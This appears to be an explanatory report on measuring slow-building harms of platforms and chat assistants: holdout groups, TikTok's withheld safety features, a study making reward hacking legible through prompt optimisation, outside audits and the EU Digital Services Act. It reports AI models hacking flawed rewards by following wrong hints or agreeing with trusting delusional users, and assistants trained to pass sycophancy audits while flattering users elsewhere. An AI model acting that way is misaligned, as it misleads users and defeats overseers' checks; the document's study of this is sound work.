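An audit of single answers can't detect harm that builds up over months, such as dependence on an assistant or loss of trust. To look for such harm, a company can keep a randomly chosen holdout group on the old version and compare it with everyone else for a year or more. A holdout can also measure the combined effect of many changes that are each too small to detect.

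Most tests of platform changes are short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and that a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Companies use the results of such short tests to launch changes they intend to keep for a long time, as *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out.

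The workshop's experts thought that short tests usually get the direction of an effect right. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

This is reassuring about most product changes, but less so about the ones relevant here, because the experts named changes to content quality as one of three areas where reversals are more common. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first worked harder to refine their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. When Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones, time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. The Netflix comparison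 also ended at two months, whereas Facebook's removal of its quality measures looked good after one month but bad after two years.

An effect can also be too small to detect early on. According to the workshop, a ranking change on social media takes around a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, only about 15% of it has appeared after a week, and detecting it then would take about 45 times as many users as detecting the full effect.

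*SQR* (2018), a guide to running online experiments, reports that companies leave most holdouts running for a long time and then end them without learning anything. It recommends a holdout mainly where people are likely to respond differently over time. A holdout can reveal changes only in what the company records. A company that tracks visits and minutes will miss a loss of well-being unless it also surveys the people in the holdout.

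Users in a holdout also miss any benefit of the new version, which is hard to justify if the change is meant to protect people. TikTok excluded a control group of about 10% of its users from changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, according to *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026). The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in February 2022. In his last two weeks he viewed more than 7,500 videos, 73% of them about sadness or personal struggles. A confidential company review, which Bloomberg reported in August 2026, found that the protections had not applied to him "by design". The review can't show whether the protections would have changed the outcome.

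Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, reports that the group included about 15 million Americans and that the purpose was to measure engagement. By the approximation used earlier for return visits, about 4 million people per group are enough to detect a change of 0.1 percentage points. Rare harms require larger groups, but a company can exclude minors, make the group no larger than the test needs and agree in advance when to end the test.

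### Making learned hacks readable

Audits and holdouts can show that a model has become worse without showing what it learned, because training stores this in billions of numbers that people can't read. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, leave the model unchanged and optimise its written instructions, so whatever the reward reinforces appears there in ordinary language.

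The method uses two language models. One carries out tasks under the current instructions. The other, which is more capable, reads the instructions, the replies and their scores, then proposes a revision. If the revision raises the average score on those tasks, the method tests it on other tasks and adds it to a pool of candidates for further revision. When the budget runs out, the method selects the instructions with the best average score.

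Biddulph and Carroll tried this with three deliberately flawed rewards:

- In multiple-choice questions, half of the prompts contained a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward went to replies that followed the hint.
- In a word puzzle, the model had to criticise its own solution, but the grader could read the criticism and mark the solution down.
- In conversations with simulated users who held delusional ideas, the reward favoured agreement if the user trusted AI and a sensible reply if the user was sceptical.

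In all three settings, instructions that produced frequent hacking usually described the hack openly. An AI monitor that read these instructions detected the hack more consistently than one that read the reasoning of models trained on the same rewards by reinforcement learning. In the third setting, those models seldom explained why they contradicted some users and agreed with others.

Readable instructions are also easy to edit. When a second language model deleted the passages about reward hacking from the instructions, the model following them hacked less and its true reward rose, although its score on the flawed reward fell. Such editing is useful when rewards are based on users' reactions, because a company can't change what people like but can delete an instruction to agree with trusting users.

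These were favourable conditions. In most runs, the optimising model was explicitly asked to look for hacks, and the editing model knew which hack to remove. The experiments covered only simple hacks that need no reasoning, and only one model carried out the tasks. The instructions may also omit a fault that the model already has, which matters for sycophancy because ordinary assistants already agree with users often. In two of the three settings, no set of instructions scored as well as reinforcement learning.

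The method may therefore be more useful for testing a reward than for replacing training. Reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model carrying out the tasks, so a company could optimise instructions first and read them to see what the reward encourages. With a reward for hearts, it might find an instruction to say goodbye warmly and often. If a model has already been trained, the company can give its replies to the optimising model, which then writes instructions for imitating them.

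### Outside audits

A company that audits itself can choose a lenient measure or keep a bad result private. Outsiders can check a product without its owner's help by having volunteers install a browser extension that records what the product shows them. The Twitter audit used this method and found more anger in the algorithmic feed than in a chronological one. The method captures real use, but the volunteers may not be typical users, and a browser extension can't record what a phone app shows.

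Researchers can also run test accounts that follow a script. If two new accounts differ only in how long they linger on sad videos, any later difference in their feeds probably comes from that behaviour, especially if it recurs across many pairs. De Freitas and colleagues similarly used scripted conversations to test how companion apps respond to a goodbye. Test accounts allow cleaner comparisons than volunteers do, but they don't react as people would, and a company that recognises them could treat them differently.

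Neither method reveals what the company optimised or what its own experiments found. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives regulators and some researchers more access. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month, and the European Commission enforces them (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including their algorithms, take effective measures to reduce those risks, and submit to independent audits. They must also give data to approved researchers who study those risks, and let other researchers use data that is already public.

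The first requirement has produced many documents but little evidence about users. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), the annual reports do not address whether companies are keeping people safe. The audits can still find fault with companies. Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the company's reasons for not checking ages across its site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

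TikTok tries to break up runs of videos that are acceptable individually but may be harmful in large numbers. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the company's 2025 risk report supports its risk rating with counts of videos removed for breaking the rules. Those counts don't measure whether users still get many permitted videos on the same theme. The report also gives the number of people who adopt TikTok's tools, but not whether the tools reduce repeated exposure.

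*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the European Commission issued preliminary findings in February 2026 against TikTok's infinite scroll and other design features, and that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In November the Commission issued more preliminary findings, on how the feed recommends more of whatever a user has interacted with. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* lists sadness, isolation and body image as subjects where such repetition can be harmful.

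*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials described the November case against TikTok as the first in which EU regulators directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. TikTok can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

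### Whether the duties reach chat assistants

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to users' mental well-being.

It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that ChatGPT is classified because of its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that many conversations involve no web search. The Act also requires companies to assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as one. If the Commission agrees, OpenAI might have to assess whether training on thumbs-up ratings makes ChatGPT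 sycophantic. If it doesn't, the risk assessment could concentrate on how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources.

The duties can also apply to a chatbot through the platform that hosts it. X is under investigation over sexual images that its assistant Grok may have generated without people's consent. Scott and Jahangir report that Google added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its 2026 assessments. A companion app below the user threshold has none of these additional duties, however strongly it optimises for engagement.

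### When the audit becomes the target

An audit measure can fail in the same way as the signal it checks. A team that knows which questions measure sycophancy can train the assistant on similar questions until it passes, while the assistant still flatters users elsewhere. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, adding safety examples to the training data improved scores on public tests but had little effect on the manipulation of simulated users.

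Selecting the version with the best audit score can distort the results even if nobody trains on the audit. Suppose a company tests 20 versions, each with a true rate of 80% acceptable answers, using 1,090 judgements per version. The best of them will score about 82.3% on average, by luck. If the company releases that version and reports its score, it will announce an improvement that doesn't exist. Testing the selected version again on new prompts removes this error.

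Rules can create the same incentive. If regulators accept counts of removed videos as evidence of safety, a platform can satisfy them by removing more videos without changing its recommendations. Auditors can make it harder to adapt to the test by replacing their questions for every audit and keeping them from the people who train the model. The Commission keeps its methods for testing TikTok secret for that reason, although secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the tests. An auditor can reduce that problem by publishing each set of questions once a new set has replaced it.
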